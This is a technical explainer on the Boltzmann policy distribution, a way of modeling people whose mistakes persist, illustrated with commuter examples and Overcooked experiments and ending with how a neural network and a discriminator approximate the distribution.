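# Modeling People Whose Mistakes Persist: The Boltzmann Policy Distribution

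## Independent errors and persistent errors

A human model, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is a mathematical rule that predicts what a person will do next. Robots that work alongside people need such models, as do programs that infer people's preferences from their choices. Designers usually build them in one of two ways. In imitation learning, they train a neural network on recordings of people doing the task, and often need a great many. In reward-based modeling, they assume that the person pursues a definite goal well but imperfectly. This takes much less data, but the designer has to specify what kinds of mistakes the person makes. The usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, treats each mistake as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, proposed that a person instead follows one imperfect policy throughout, so that anyone who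 sees a mistake has some reason to expect it again.

### The commuter who keeps taking route A

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with the example of a person who walks to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best. An observer sees the person take route A on each of the first four days and has to predict which route they will take on day five.

Most people would bet on A, but Boltzmann rationality predicts B. Explaining why requires a few terms. Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The commuter's task needs only one state, "at home on a working morning". An *action* is a choice available in that state, here one of the three routes. After each action the person enters a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. (Whichever route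 the commuter takes, the next working morning starts at home again.) A *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. Here it could be minus the length of the walk in minutes.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in every state. "Always A" is a policy, and so is "B nine mornings in ten, otherwise C". A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions that occurs. Its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The expected return J(π) is the average return over all the trajectories π might produce.

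Many policies can produce the same trajectory, such as four mornings on route A. The policy "always A" produces it with certainty, while a commuter who tosses a coin each morning between A and B produces it one time in sixteen.

### Why four days of evidence change nothing

Boltzmann rationality is a probability distribution over trajectories. It makes each trajectory τ likely in proportion to the exponential of its return, scaled by a number β:

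$$p_{\text{BR}}(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta G(\tau')}}$$

Here G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and the denominator sums over every possible trajectory so that the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the model favors high return. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows, almost all the probability goes to the best trajectory. The idea goes back to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on individual choice, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making.

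Suppose, for illustration, that the walk takes 12 minutes by route A, 10 by route B and 15 by route C, that β is 1 per minute, and that there is no discounting. Each morning the model gives route B a probability of about 88 percent, route A about 12 percent and route C less than 1 percent.

The prediction for day five follows in two steps. The first is to notice that a single policy generates the whole distribution over trajectories. This is the maximum-entropy policy, which earns return but also collects a bonus for randomizing between actions. The probability of a trajectory is therefore a product, with one factor for each transition and one for each choice:

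$$p_{\text{BR}}(\tau) = p(s_1)\;\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_1 \mid s_1)\;p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\;\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots$$

The second step is to ask for the probability of the next action given everything so far. By the definition of conditional probability this is a ratio:

$$p_{\text{BR}}(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t) = \frac{p_{\text{BR}}(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)}{p_{\text{BR}}(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)} = \pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

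Every factor from the past appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the policy's probability for the present state. On day five the model still gives route B 88 percent, as it did on day one. Under the invented numbers, the chance of four A's in a row was about one in 5,000, and the model can represent that streak only as chance.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) show that the trajectory formula is sound when each action has one certain outcome. If outcomes are random, weighting trajectories by their return also rewards good luck. In their example, a traveler can take a long, sure path to the goal or a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time. The formula can predict the shortcut, as though the traveler could choose the lucky outcome in exchange for a small penalty. The "causal" version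 of the model fixes this by having the person randomize over actions without changing the probabilities of their outcomes. This version still consists of a single policy, so the cancellation still holds. With a fixed end time, the policy may also depend on the timestep, but it does not depend on what the person did before.

An *independent error* is a departure from the best action that, given the state, carries no information about later departures. The definition includes "given the state" because an error can change the state. A cook who walks to the wrong counter will start the next step from there. The model accounts for the cook's new position, but it can't infer that this cook has a habit of walking to that counter. A *persistent error* is a departure from the best action that the same person tends to repeat.

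All of this assumes that the observer knows both the reward and β. If either is uncertain, past actions help predict future ones. Suppose the observer doubts that the commuter cares only about short walks. Four mornings on route A are then evidence of, say, a liking for the park along the way, and the forecast for day five shifts toward A. Gleave and Toyer describe a Bayesian method of this sort, which keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it as the observer sees more behavior. This method predicts the repetition, but it mistakes the commuter's error for a preference.

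Treating β as uncertain helps only to a limited extent. If the observer starts with even odds on β = 1 and β = 0, four choices of route A are about 63 times more likely under β = 0, so the observer becomes nearly sure that this commuter picks at random. The forecast for route B drops from 60 percent to 34 percent, and the forecast for route A rises to 33 percent. Route A will never overtake B, because the model ranks the shorter walk higher at every β above zero. The observer also has to keep updating its beliefs about β. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests placing a prior over β and averaging over it to obtain one policy for the person. For people who err between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time, it suggests a prior concentrated on values from about 3 to 7. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance about β, but an average that is computed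 once and never updated is again a single policy, which treats errors as independent.

An observer can learn from repeated choices only about something unknown that stays fixed between them. Once the reward and β are known, Boltzmann rationality leaves nothing like that to learn. Laidlaw and Dragan treat the whole policy as unknown, with a probability density proportional to exp(βJ(π)), so each further morning on which the person chooses A can strengthen the hypothesis "always A".

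### Three meanings of "systematic"

Laidlaw and Dragan aim to model "systematic" errors, which they define as deviations from the best behavior that are consistent over time instead of independent. Other researchers use the word for different things, so it is easy to overestimate what the model does.

A persistent error can mean one that a particular person repeats. Chess is a good place to study such errors because there are extensive records of individual players' games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of typical human players, and trained copies of it further on the games of single individuals. The personal copies predicted their player's moves more accurately, by more than four percentage points on average, and the gain extended from good moves to serious blunders.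 The copies could also identify a player from mistakes alone, which would not be possible if blunders were independent deviations from a common standard of play. However, the method needs thousands of examples per person, so a robot could not use it with a partner it has just met.

"Systematic" can also describe an error that most people share, which is what psychologists usually mean by a bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* addresses this kind of error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of outputs from an AI model. With a fixed β, the fitting procedure treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise. Noise averages out as more people answer, but a shared bias still ends up in the reward function.

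Finally, certain states can lead to errors regardless of who is in them. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with six pieces or fewer, 24.6 million from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments. Computers have solved these positions completely, so a blunder can be defined objectively as a move that worsens the result under perfect play. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Even a crude measure of difficulty, based on the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders, was very informative.

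A distribution over policies can model errors that one person repeats, but it does little to predict in advance the errors that people share. If two mistakes lower expected return by the same amount, exp(βJ(π)) makes them equally probable, even if nearly everyone makes one and nobody makes the other, so a modeler who knows which is common has to add that information by hand. Otherwise, the model can learn to predict a common mistake only from observations of each person making it. The distribution can also represent errors specific to certain states, because a policy has separate probabilities for every state and can easily describe someone who goes wrong in only one corner of the kitchen. Any model built on reward, including Boltzmann rationality, predicts more errors where errors lose little reward or where most of the options are bad. But a position can be hard for people for reasons unrelated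 to the stakes, and neither Boltzmann rationality nor the policy distribution accounts for that.

### Do people repeat their mistakes?

The argument for the policy distribution rests on the empirical claim that someone who meets a situation again will probably do what they did last time, and will act similarly in similar situations. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest several causes, including consistent biases, muscle memory and limited mental computing power. They cite two studies from personality psychology as evidence.

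In the older study, from 1991, David Funder and C. Randall Colvin videotaped 140 undergraduates in three laboratory settings and collected personality descriptions of them from friends and acquaintances. They examined how consistent each student's behavior was across the settings and between the laboratory and daily life. They found impressive consistency "at the level of psychological meaning", though more in some behaviors than in others. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter that draws on the study, expressive behavior, such as how loudly someone talks, tends to carry over between situations, while goal-directed behavior, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation.

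In *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) asked 202 undergraduates on four occasions over four weeks to describe a situation from the day before. The students rated both the situation and their own behavior in it using standard sets of descriptions. Their ratings of their behavior were consistent across the four situations, and more consistent when the situations were more alike. Personality still predicted consistency after the researchers controlled for that similarity.

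This is fairly indirect support. Both studies measured broad patterns of behavior, one of them through self-reports, and neither counted errors in a task with a known best action. The textbook's remark about goal-directed behavior is also a slightly awkward fit, because walking to work and cooking soup are both goal-directed. But the finding that people behave similarly in similar situations is close to what the model requires, since the same state recurs often in a repetitive task.

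Real commuters provide better evidence. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a strike on the London Underground that closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. Numbered payment cards let them follow individual travelers before, during and after the strike. Some commuters who had to find another route kept using it after every station reopened, which suggests that their old route had never been the best one. The economists estimate that a significant fraction of commuters had been taking a suboptimal route day after day.

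The London case also shows that errors can be "systematic" in several senses at once. Part of the cause was common to everyone. Distances on the schematic Underground map correlate with real ones at only 0.22, on an estimate that Larcom and colleagues cite. The lasting changes were larger in areas where the map distorts more, so the errors also depended on place. For any one traveler, the result was a habit that an observer could have predicted from the traveler's behavior the week before. Two days of disruption could end that habit, a change that a model with a fixed policy for each person cannot represent.

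### Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan test their model mainly on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to study teamwork between people and AI systems. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which adds 20 points to their shared score. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. In the later version that Laidlaw and Dragan used, a cook must also interact with the full pot to start it cooking. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and Laidlaw and Dragan use three of them. In Cramped Room, space is so tight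 that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to circulate between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone, so one must pass things to the other. Carroll and colleagues also recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per layout. The game suits the question because everyone knows the reward and a player returns to the same few states many times within minutes. Misreading a partner's habits also hurts the team's performance. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when the best plan is for the human to add an onion to a half-full pot while the AI fetches a dish for the finished soup. The human goes for a dish instead, and an AI cook that expects optimal play keeps walking toward its own.

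## Defining a probability distribution over whole policies

Boltzmann rationality assigns a probability to every trajectory. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) applies the same exponential rule to policies. Laidlaw and Dragan define it by the density

$$p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, β is the inverse temperature, and ∝ means "proportional to". Each time J(π) rises by 1/β, the density grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The model assumes that a person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps it. Their actions can still vary from day to day, because a policy may itself randomize, but the probabilities behind those actions stay fixed.

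An observer doesn't know which policy the person drew. After watching some actions, the observer multiplies the density of each policy by the probability that this policy would have produced them:

$$p(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \propto p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over policies that takes the observed actions into account. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are the same under every policy, so they drop out. To predict the next action, the observer averages over all policies, weighting each by its posterior density:

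$$p_{\text{BPD}}(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; d\pi$$

Under Boltzmann rationality, the factors for past actions canceled because there was only one policy. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, each policy has its own factors, so policies that made the observed actions likely gain weight and the others lose it.

Weighting policies by the exponential of their value is older than the name "Boltzmann policy distribution". Syed and Schapire (2012), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, used this weighting as a prior over the policies of a "mentor" whose behavior a program has to learn. They then searched for the single most probable policy instead of averaging over all of them. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, averaged over policies as a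 step toward inferring a person's reward function.

### Why the density needs a base distribution

Over a fixed number of days, a commuter has a finite number of possible trajectories, so Boltzmann rationality can assign a probability to each one. Policies form a continuum, because the commuter's chance of taking route A could be any number between 0 and 1, so only ranges of policies have positive probability. The formula exp(βJ(π)) is therefore incomplete until the modeler chooses a base distribution, which sets how much each range counts before accounting for reward.

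No choice of base weight over policies is neutral. Suppose that there are only two routes, that p is the daily chance of taking the worse one, and that βJ falls by 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. One modeler spreads the base weight evenly over p. Another spreads it evenly over p², the chance of taking the worse route two days running, which describes the same policies. The first modeler gives the worse route a 34 percent chance on the first morning, and the second gives it 54 percent. Spreading the weight evenly over p² has the same effect as spreading it evenly over p and then seeing the person take the worse route once.

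Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, independently of every other state. The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, which is what a policy supplies in each state. With the same parameter α for every action, it gives

$$p_{\text{base}}(\pi) \propto \prod_{s} \prod_{a} \pi(a \mid s)^{\alpha - 1}$$

At α = 1 the exponent is zero and every mixture of actions has equal weight. Lowering α below 1 shifts weight toward policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, while raising it above 1 favors policies that spread their choices evenly. With two actions, policies that pick the same action at least 95 percent of the time make up 58 percent of the base distribution at α = 0.2 and 10 percent at α = 1.

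The complete BPD is the product of this base distribution and exp(βJ(π)). Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, arrived at the same product for a different purpose, which was to train AI agents by exploring several good policies at once. They looked for the distribution q that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}[J(\pi)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(q \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

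where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from the base distribution. The solution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(βJ). In other words, of all the distributions with a given average return, the BPD departs least from the base. If β is very small, the solution just reproduces the base distribution. If β is very large, it gathers around the best policies.

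In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a base that was flat over a neural network's weights, not over action probabilities. By the argument about p and p², these are different assumptions about behavior, even though the formula is the same.

### A commuter with two routes

The example with two routes is small enough to work out in full. Let p be the daily chance of taking route A, the worse one, and let always taking A cost 2 in units of β times return. Then βJ equals a constant minus 2p, and the density over p is proportional to

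$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}e^{-2p}$$

A commuter with a given p takes route A on n mornings in a row with probability pⁿ. The forecast for the next morning is therefore

$$P(\text{A next} \mid n \text{ A's so far}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\; p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}e^{-2p}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\; p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}e^{-2p}\,dp}$$

For α = 1 and no observations, the two integrals are 0.148 and 0.432, and their ratio is 0.34. After one morning on route A they are 0.081 and 0.148, and the ratio is 0.54. The same calculation fills in the rest:

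| Mornings on route A so far | Forecast for A, α = 1 | Forecast for A, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

With either value of α, a single morning makes route A the more likely choice for the next. A model of independent errors that began at a probability of 0.34 or 0.20 would still predict the same probability on day five. The BPD predicts that route A is now more likely without changing the reward function, so the observer doesn't have to conclude that the commuter likes route A.

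Syed and Schapire pick the most probable policy, whereas averaging over policies gives a more cautious forecast. At α = 1, the most probable value of p is 0 before any observation, 0.5 after one A, and 1 after two. An observer who used only that value would predict route B with certainty on the first morning and route A with certainty on the third. At α = 0.2, the method can't pick a single policy before any observation, because the density is infinite at both p = 0 and p = 1.

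In their version of the example, Laidlaw and Dragan give routes A, B and C rewards of 4, 5 and 1. Boltzmann rationality predicts route B with 72 percent probability every day. Once the person has taken route A on four mornings, the BPD predicts A with 73 percent probability. Both figures match a calculation with β = 1, α = 1 and a J that counts only one day's reward. For the first morning, the same calculation gives BPD probabilities of 46 percent for B, 35 percent for A and 19 percent for C. At an equal β, the BPD therefore initially gives the best route a much lower probability than Boltzmann rationality does, because it averages over many policies that mix the three routes.

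### Choosing β

The parameter β means different things in the two models. In Boltzmann rationality, it scales the reward lost through a single mistake, while in the BPD it scales the discounted total reward lost through all the mistakes a habit will produce. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a habit that loses the same reward at every time step loses ten times as much in total as a single lapse. With γ = 0.99, the value that Laidlaw and Dragan use for Overcooked, it loses a hundred times as much.

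The table assumed a total penalty of 2. At γ = 0.9 this is only 0.2 per morning, for which Boltzmann rationality would give route A 45 percent. If the penalty for one morning on route A is instead 2, as in the earlier example where A took two minutes longer and β was 1 per minute, Boltzmann rationality gives A about 12 percent when there are only two routes. The total penalty for the habit is then 20, and at α = 1 the BPD initially gives A 5 percent. This rises to only 25 percent after four mornings on route A, and takes ten mornings to pass one half. The BPD always learns from repetition, but whether it learns quickly enough to be useful depends on β and the horizon of J.

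This seems to favor a low β, but bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, so a low β leaves them with most of the probability. For example, suppose a commuter must choose correctly between two turnings at each of 20 junctions to earn a reward of 1 for arriving. Under a uniform base distribution, fewer than one policy in 10²¹ arrives more than half the time. Such a policy can have at most e^β times the density of one that never arrives. So for any β up to 50, policies that usually fail still hold most of the probability, and the model predicts that the commuter will wander. Boltzmann rationality has a milder version of this problem. Only one of about a million sequences of turnings succeeds, and a β of 14 is enough to make it more likely than all the others combined.

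Overcooked has far more states than this, and making a soup takes a long series of correct moves. Laidlaw and Dragan set the temperature 1/β to 0.1 for both models, which they report was the highest value that kept the return from falling to almost nothing. This rule needs no human data, but it selects the most error-prone population that can still cook, and there is no particular reason to expect real players to match it. Using the same β also doesn't make the two models equally strict, since one penalizes lapses and the other penalizes habits.

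Syed and Schapire also offer no principled way to set the corresponding number in their model, beyond raising it when the mentor performs better. Their experiments suggest that the exact number may not matter much once there is enough data. They generated mentors in 30-by-30 mazes and gave the learning program a reward function that included the goal but left out all the obstacles, so the mentor's policy was good but not optimal under that reward function. The value-based belief improved the program's estimate of the policy across settings of the number that spanned three orders of magnitude. When they corrupted the mentor's policy in another test, the belief still helped even when the mentor achieved only about 80 percent of the best possible value. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that both Boltzmann rationality and the BPD may predict poorly if a person is very far from optimal.

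### Choosing α

The parameter α controls how quickly the model learns. Without rewards, a Dirichlet distribution works like a tally that starts with α imaginary choices of each action. After one real choice of route A, the forecast for A is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 67 percent for α = 1 and 86 percent for α = 0.2. Route A's lower reward reduces these forecasts to the 54 and 71 percent in the table.

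A low α also lowers the forecast for A on the first morning. Nearly every policy then chooses either A or B almost always, and those that choose A incur almost the full penalty for the error, whereas a typical policy that mixes the routes freely incurs only part of it. As α approaches zero, only "always A" and "always B" remain, so the predicted probability of A starts at 12 percent and jumps to 100 percent after A is observed once. That would be a poor model of anyone who does choose at random each morning, so a modeler who lowers α is assuming that people are consistent.

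Laidlaw and Dragan chose α = 0.2. They plotted the resulting policies for one state in Cramped Room, where a cook has six possible actions. At α = 0.2 the policies almost always take one of three particular actions and rarely mix them, whereas at α = 1 they tend to randomize over all six.

They based the choice on an analysis of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They calculated it between the actions at pairs of timesteps, given the states at both. For Boltzmann rationality it is zero by construction. For the BPD it is positive, and higher at α = 0.2 than at α = 1, because a nearly deterministic policy can be identified from fewer actions. Their color scale ends at 0.3. If the unit is nats, six equally likely actions that determined each other completely would have a mutual information of about 1.8, so the dependence is real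 but far from total. This analysis describes only the model. The evidence that people are this consistent comes from a separate comparison on recorded human play, in which α = 0.2 predicted better than α = 1 on all three layouts.

An even Dirichlet favors no action over another, but a modeler could instead build a preference for good actions into the base distribution and omit exp(βJ). Syed and Schapire tested that alternative in mazes where every action had a "twin" with exactly the same effect, which creates many different policies of equal value. In each state, their Dirichlet favored the optimal actions equally. For some settings it did better than the value-based belief when there was little data, but it did worse as the data grew. They explain that a Dirichlet has to treat one particular policy as the most probable, which skews the estimate if the mentor follows a different one, even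 if both have high value. A value-based belief gives equally good policies the same weight, so only the observations distinguish them.

### Does behavior in one state predict behavior in another?

The commuter has faced the same choice every morning, but a cook in a kitchen passes through many states. A model that learned about each state separately could predict a mistake in a given state only after the cook had made it there. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people take "similar actions in similar states". Under the BPD, they write, an action in one state can help predict actions in others, though whether it does depends on the task.

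The base distribution treats the states as independent, so any link between them has to come through J(π). The expected return is a sum over states:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s, a)$$

where d_π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. Suppose that the visits do not depend on the policy, so that d_π(s) is the same number d(s) for everyone. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the whole density splits into one factor per state:

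$$p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi) \propto \prod_s \Big[\, p_s\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\; e^{\,\beta\, d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) R(s,a)} \Big]$$

Here p_s is the Dirichlet distribution for state s. The probability of the observed actions is also a product over states, and an action in state s contributes only to the factor for s, so observing actions in one state doesn't change the forecast for another.

For example, suppose a commuter chooses between routes A and B each morning. Some mornings are dry and some are wet, the weather does not depend on the route, and B is better in both cases. After seeing the commuter take A on four dry mornings, an observer using the BPD will predict A for the next dry morning. On the first wet morning, however, the observer's prediction will be the same as it was before any observations. Most people would expect the commuter to keep taking A in the rain, but the BPD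 does not carry the habit over, because neither the base distribution nor J represents any similarity between wet and dry mornings.

States become linked when actions affect which states come next. Suppose the commuter has to turn correctly at two junctions, and a wrong turn at the first ends the trip. Let the chances of a wrong turn be p₁ and p₂, let α = 1, and let βJ = 4(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The forecast chance of a wrong turn starts at 30 percent for the first junction and 28 percent for the second, if the commuter reaches it. After four mornings with a wrong turn at the first junction, the forecasts rise to 78 percent and 39 percent, even though the commuter has never been observed at the second junction.

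This happens because someone who rarely reaches the second junction loses little by being bad at it, not because the two junctions are alike. J therefore hardly favors good policies there, and the forecast moves back toward the base distribution. The predicted chance of a wrong turn there can approach 50 percent but never exceed it. If the commuter's real habit is to turn left everywhere, and left is wrong at both junctions, the model cannot infer from the first junction that the habit applies at the second.

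Errors at one choice can also make errors at the other less likely. Suppose that the second choice is a chance to repair the first, so that the commuter loses reward only by getting both wrong, and let βJ = −4p₁p₂. The second choice then matters more for someone who often gets the first wrong. An observer who sees the commuter get the first choice wrong four times, and never sees the second, should lower the predicted chance of an error at the second from 38 to 27 percent. Whether a person who is careless at one point in a task is more or less likely to be careless at another therefore depends on how the reward combines the two.

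Syed and Schapire called the link between states in their own model a useful "coupling" property, and contrasted their model with a Dirichlet belief, which lacks this property. The link certainly exists in their mazes, because every move changes which cell comes next. It arises in their derivation because the value of choosing well in a state is weighted by the discounted probability of being there at that time, and this probability depends on the policy in earlier states. β therefore has almost no influence in states that a person seldom reaches. In those states, the prediction comes mostly from the base distribution until the observer has seen the person act.

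Overcooked has links of this kind everywhere, since each step determines where a cook stands next. The mutual-information analysis does not isolate them, because it covers pairs of timesteps and the cooks may be in the same state at both. The dependence would then only reflect a cook repeating a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan also calculated it for a neural-network approximation of the BPD, which may add links that the exact BPD lacks. The network computes the policy for every state from the same weights and the same latent vector, a list of hidden numbers that selects one policy, so it may well treat similar-looking states in a similar way. Their training method penalizes departures from the independent base distribution, but it checks only ten state-action pairs at a time, so some of this similarity could remain. That might make the approximation better than the exact distribution at predicting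 people.

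## Computing the distribution with a neural network

For the commuter with two routes, the forecast took two integrals over a single number, p. A policy for Overcooked has six action probabilities in every state, and because they add up to 1, five of them are free. Two cooks who share six squares of floor, each facing one of four directions, can be arranged in 480 ways, without counting onions, dishes or soup. A policy therefore has at least 2,400 free numbers. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁴⁰⁰ policies to sum over. The sum can't be split into a smaller one for each state, because J(π) links the states. Finding J(π) for one policy also means playing many games with it.

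Boltzmann rationality avoids this problem because a single policy represents its whole distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods could sample from the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) by moving through it in small random steps. However, Liu and colleagues warn that such methods may converge slowly on this kind of target because every estimate of J is noisy. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network to generate policies that approximately follow the BPD.

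### Turning random numbers into policies

The network has two inputs. One is the state s, and the other is a latent vector z, a list of n independent random numbers from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The output is a list of action probabilities:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = f_\theta(s, z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Holding z fixed and varying s gives one complete policy, and a new z gives another. Drawing z at random therefore gives a distribution over policies, written q_θ(π).

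The commuter shows how this can work. With α = 1 and a total penalty of 2 for always taking route A, the BPD has a density over p proportional to e^(−2p). One latent number is enough to reproduce it exactly, with the function

$$p = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1 - (1 - e^{-2})\,\Phi(z)\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below z. Values of −1, 0 and 1 for z give commuters who take route A on 7, 28 and 65 percent of mornings. In larger tasks nobody can write the function down, so the network has to learn an approximation.

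Laidlaw and Dragan first tried this in a small grid where an agent walks around an obstacle to an apple tree and carries each apple back to a basket. They used two latent numbers. After training, one controlled which way the agent went around the obstacle to the tree and the other controlled which way it went back, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

In Overcooked, one network controls both cooks, and both receive the same z for the whole game. Laidlaw and Dragan justify the single network by noting that the cooks share all their rewards, so the game is equivalent to one player choosing two actions at a time. J(π) is then the score of two cooks with the same z, so a habit can get a high weight even if it works only with a partner who has a matching habit.

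### The training objective

To bring q_θ close to the BPD, Laidlaw and Dragan minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[\log q(\pi) - \log p(\pi)\big]$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. The average runs over policies drawn from q, the approximation, and this will matter later.

The logarithm of the BPD's density is log p_base(π) + βJ(π) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Putting this into the definition gives

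$$D(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{BPD}}) = \log Z - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}[\beta J(\pi)] - D(q_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})\Big)$$

Z is unknown, but it doesn't depend on θ, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the expression in the large brackets. That expression is β times the objective that Liu and colleagues maximized, but the search now covers only distributions the network can produce.

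Laidlaw and Dragan reach the same expression in two steps. They first write the objective as expected return plus entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}[\beta J(\pi)] + \mathcal{H}(q_\theta)$$

For a continuous distribution, entropy depends on how volume is measured. The paper measures volume with the same base distribution that defines the BPD, so the entropy equals a constant minus D(q_θ ‖ p_base). Ordinary entropy, which gives equal volumes of action probabilities equal weight, would amount to setting α = 1.

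### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Playing games with the generated policies gives an estimate of the expected return. The divergence from the base distribution is harder to estimate because it involves q_θ(π), the density of a policy π under the network. Drawing policies from the network is easy, but computing that density would mean finding every z that produces the policy and calculating how much the network stretches the space around each one.

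Huszár (2017) reviewed ways around this problem in *Variational Inference using Implicit Distributions*. Laidlaw and Dragan use one of them, training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two distributions apart. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) independently developed an equivalent method in *Adversarial Variational Bayes*.

The discriminator assigns a score d(π) to each policy. Training pushes the score up for policies from q_θ and down for policies from the base distribution, by minimizing

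$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}\big[\log(1 + e^{-d(\pi)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[\log(1 + e^{d(\pi)})\big]$$

Suppose the discriminator is flexible enough to give every policy its own score. Each policy then poses a separate problem, which is to choose the number d that minimizes

$$q_\theta(\pi)\log(1 + e^{-d}) + p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\log(1 + e^{d})$$

The derivative with respect to d is

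$$\frac{-q_\theta(\pi) + p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\,e^{d}}{1 + e^{d}}$$

It is negative for small d and positive for large d, and it equals zero when

$$d(\pi) = \log\frac{q_\theta(\pi)}{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)}$$

So the best score is the logarithm of the density ratio. If a policy is three times as dense under q_θ as under the base distribution, the odds are three to one that it came from the network, and its score is log 3, or about 1.1. The average of this log ratio over policies from q_θ is, by definition, D(q_θ ‖ p_base). The objective becomes

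$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}\big[\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)\big]$$

The best d depends on θ, since changing the network changes q_θ, but Huszár shows that this dependence can be ignored when computing the gradient. The omitted term is the average of ∂ log q_θ(π)/∂θ over policies drawn from q_θ. This average is zero because it equals the derivative of the total probability, which is always 1.

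This holds only at the current θ, so the discriminator has to be updated as the network changes. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the network would do best by ignoring z and always producing the one policy with the highest βJ − d. Mescheder and colleagues describe the same collapse in their own setting. As a remedy, they mention updating the discriminator several times for each update of the other network. According to *Kernel Implicit Variational Inference* (2017), keeping the discriminator up to date is especially hard at the start of training.

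### One round of training

Each round for Overcooked goes as follows, with numbers from the command that Laidlaw and Dragan published with their code:

1. Draw 250 latent vectors and play 100,000 timesteps with the resulting policies, which works out at one 400-step game per policy.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these policies from draws of the base distribution.
3. Use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to estimate how θ should change to raise the return. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
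4. Compute how θ should change to lower the discriminator's score, by tracing the score back through the discriminator to the policy network (backpropagation).
5. Change θ in the combined direction and start again.

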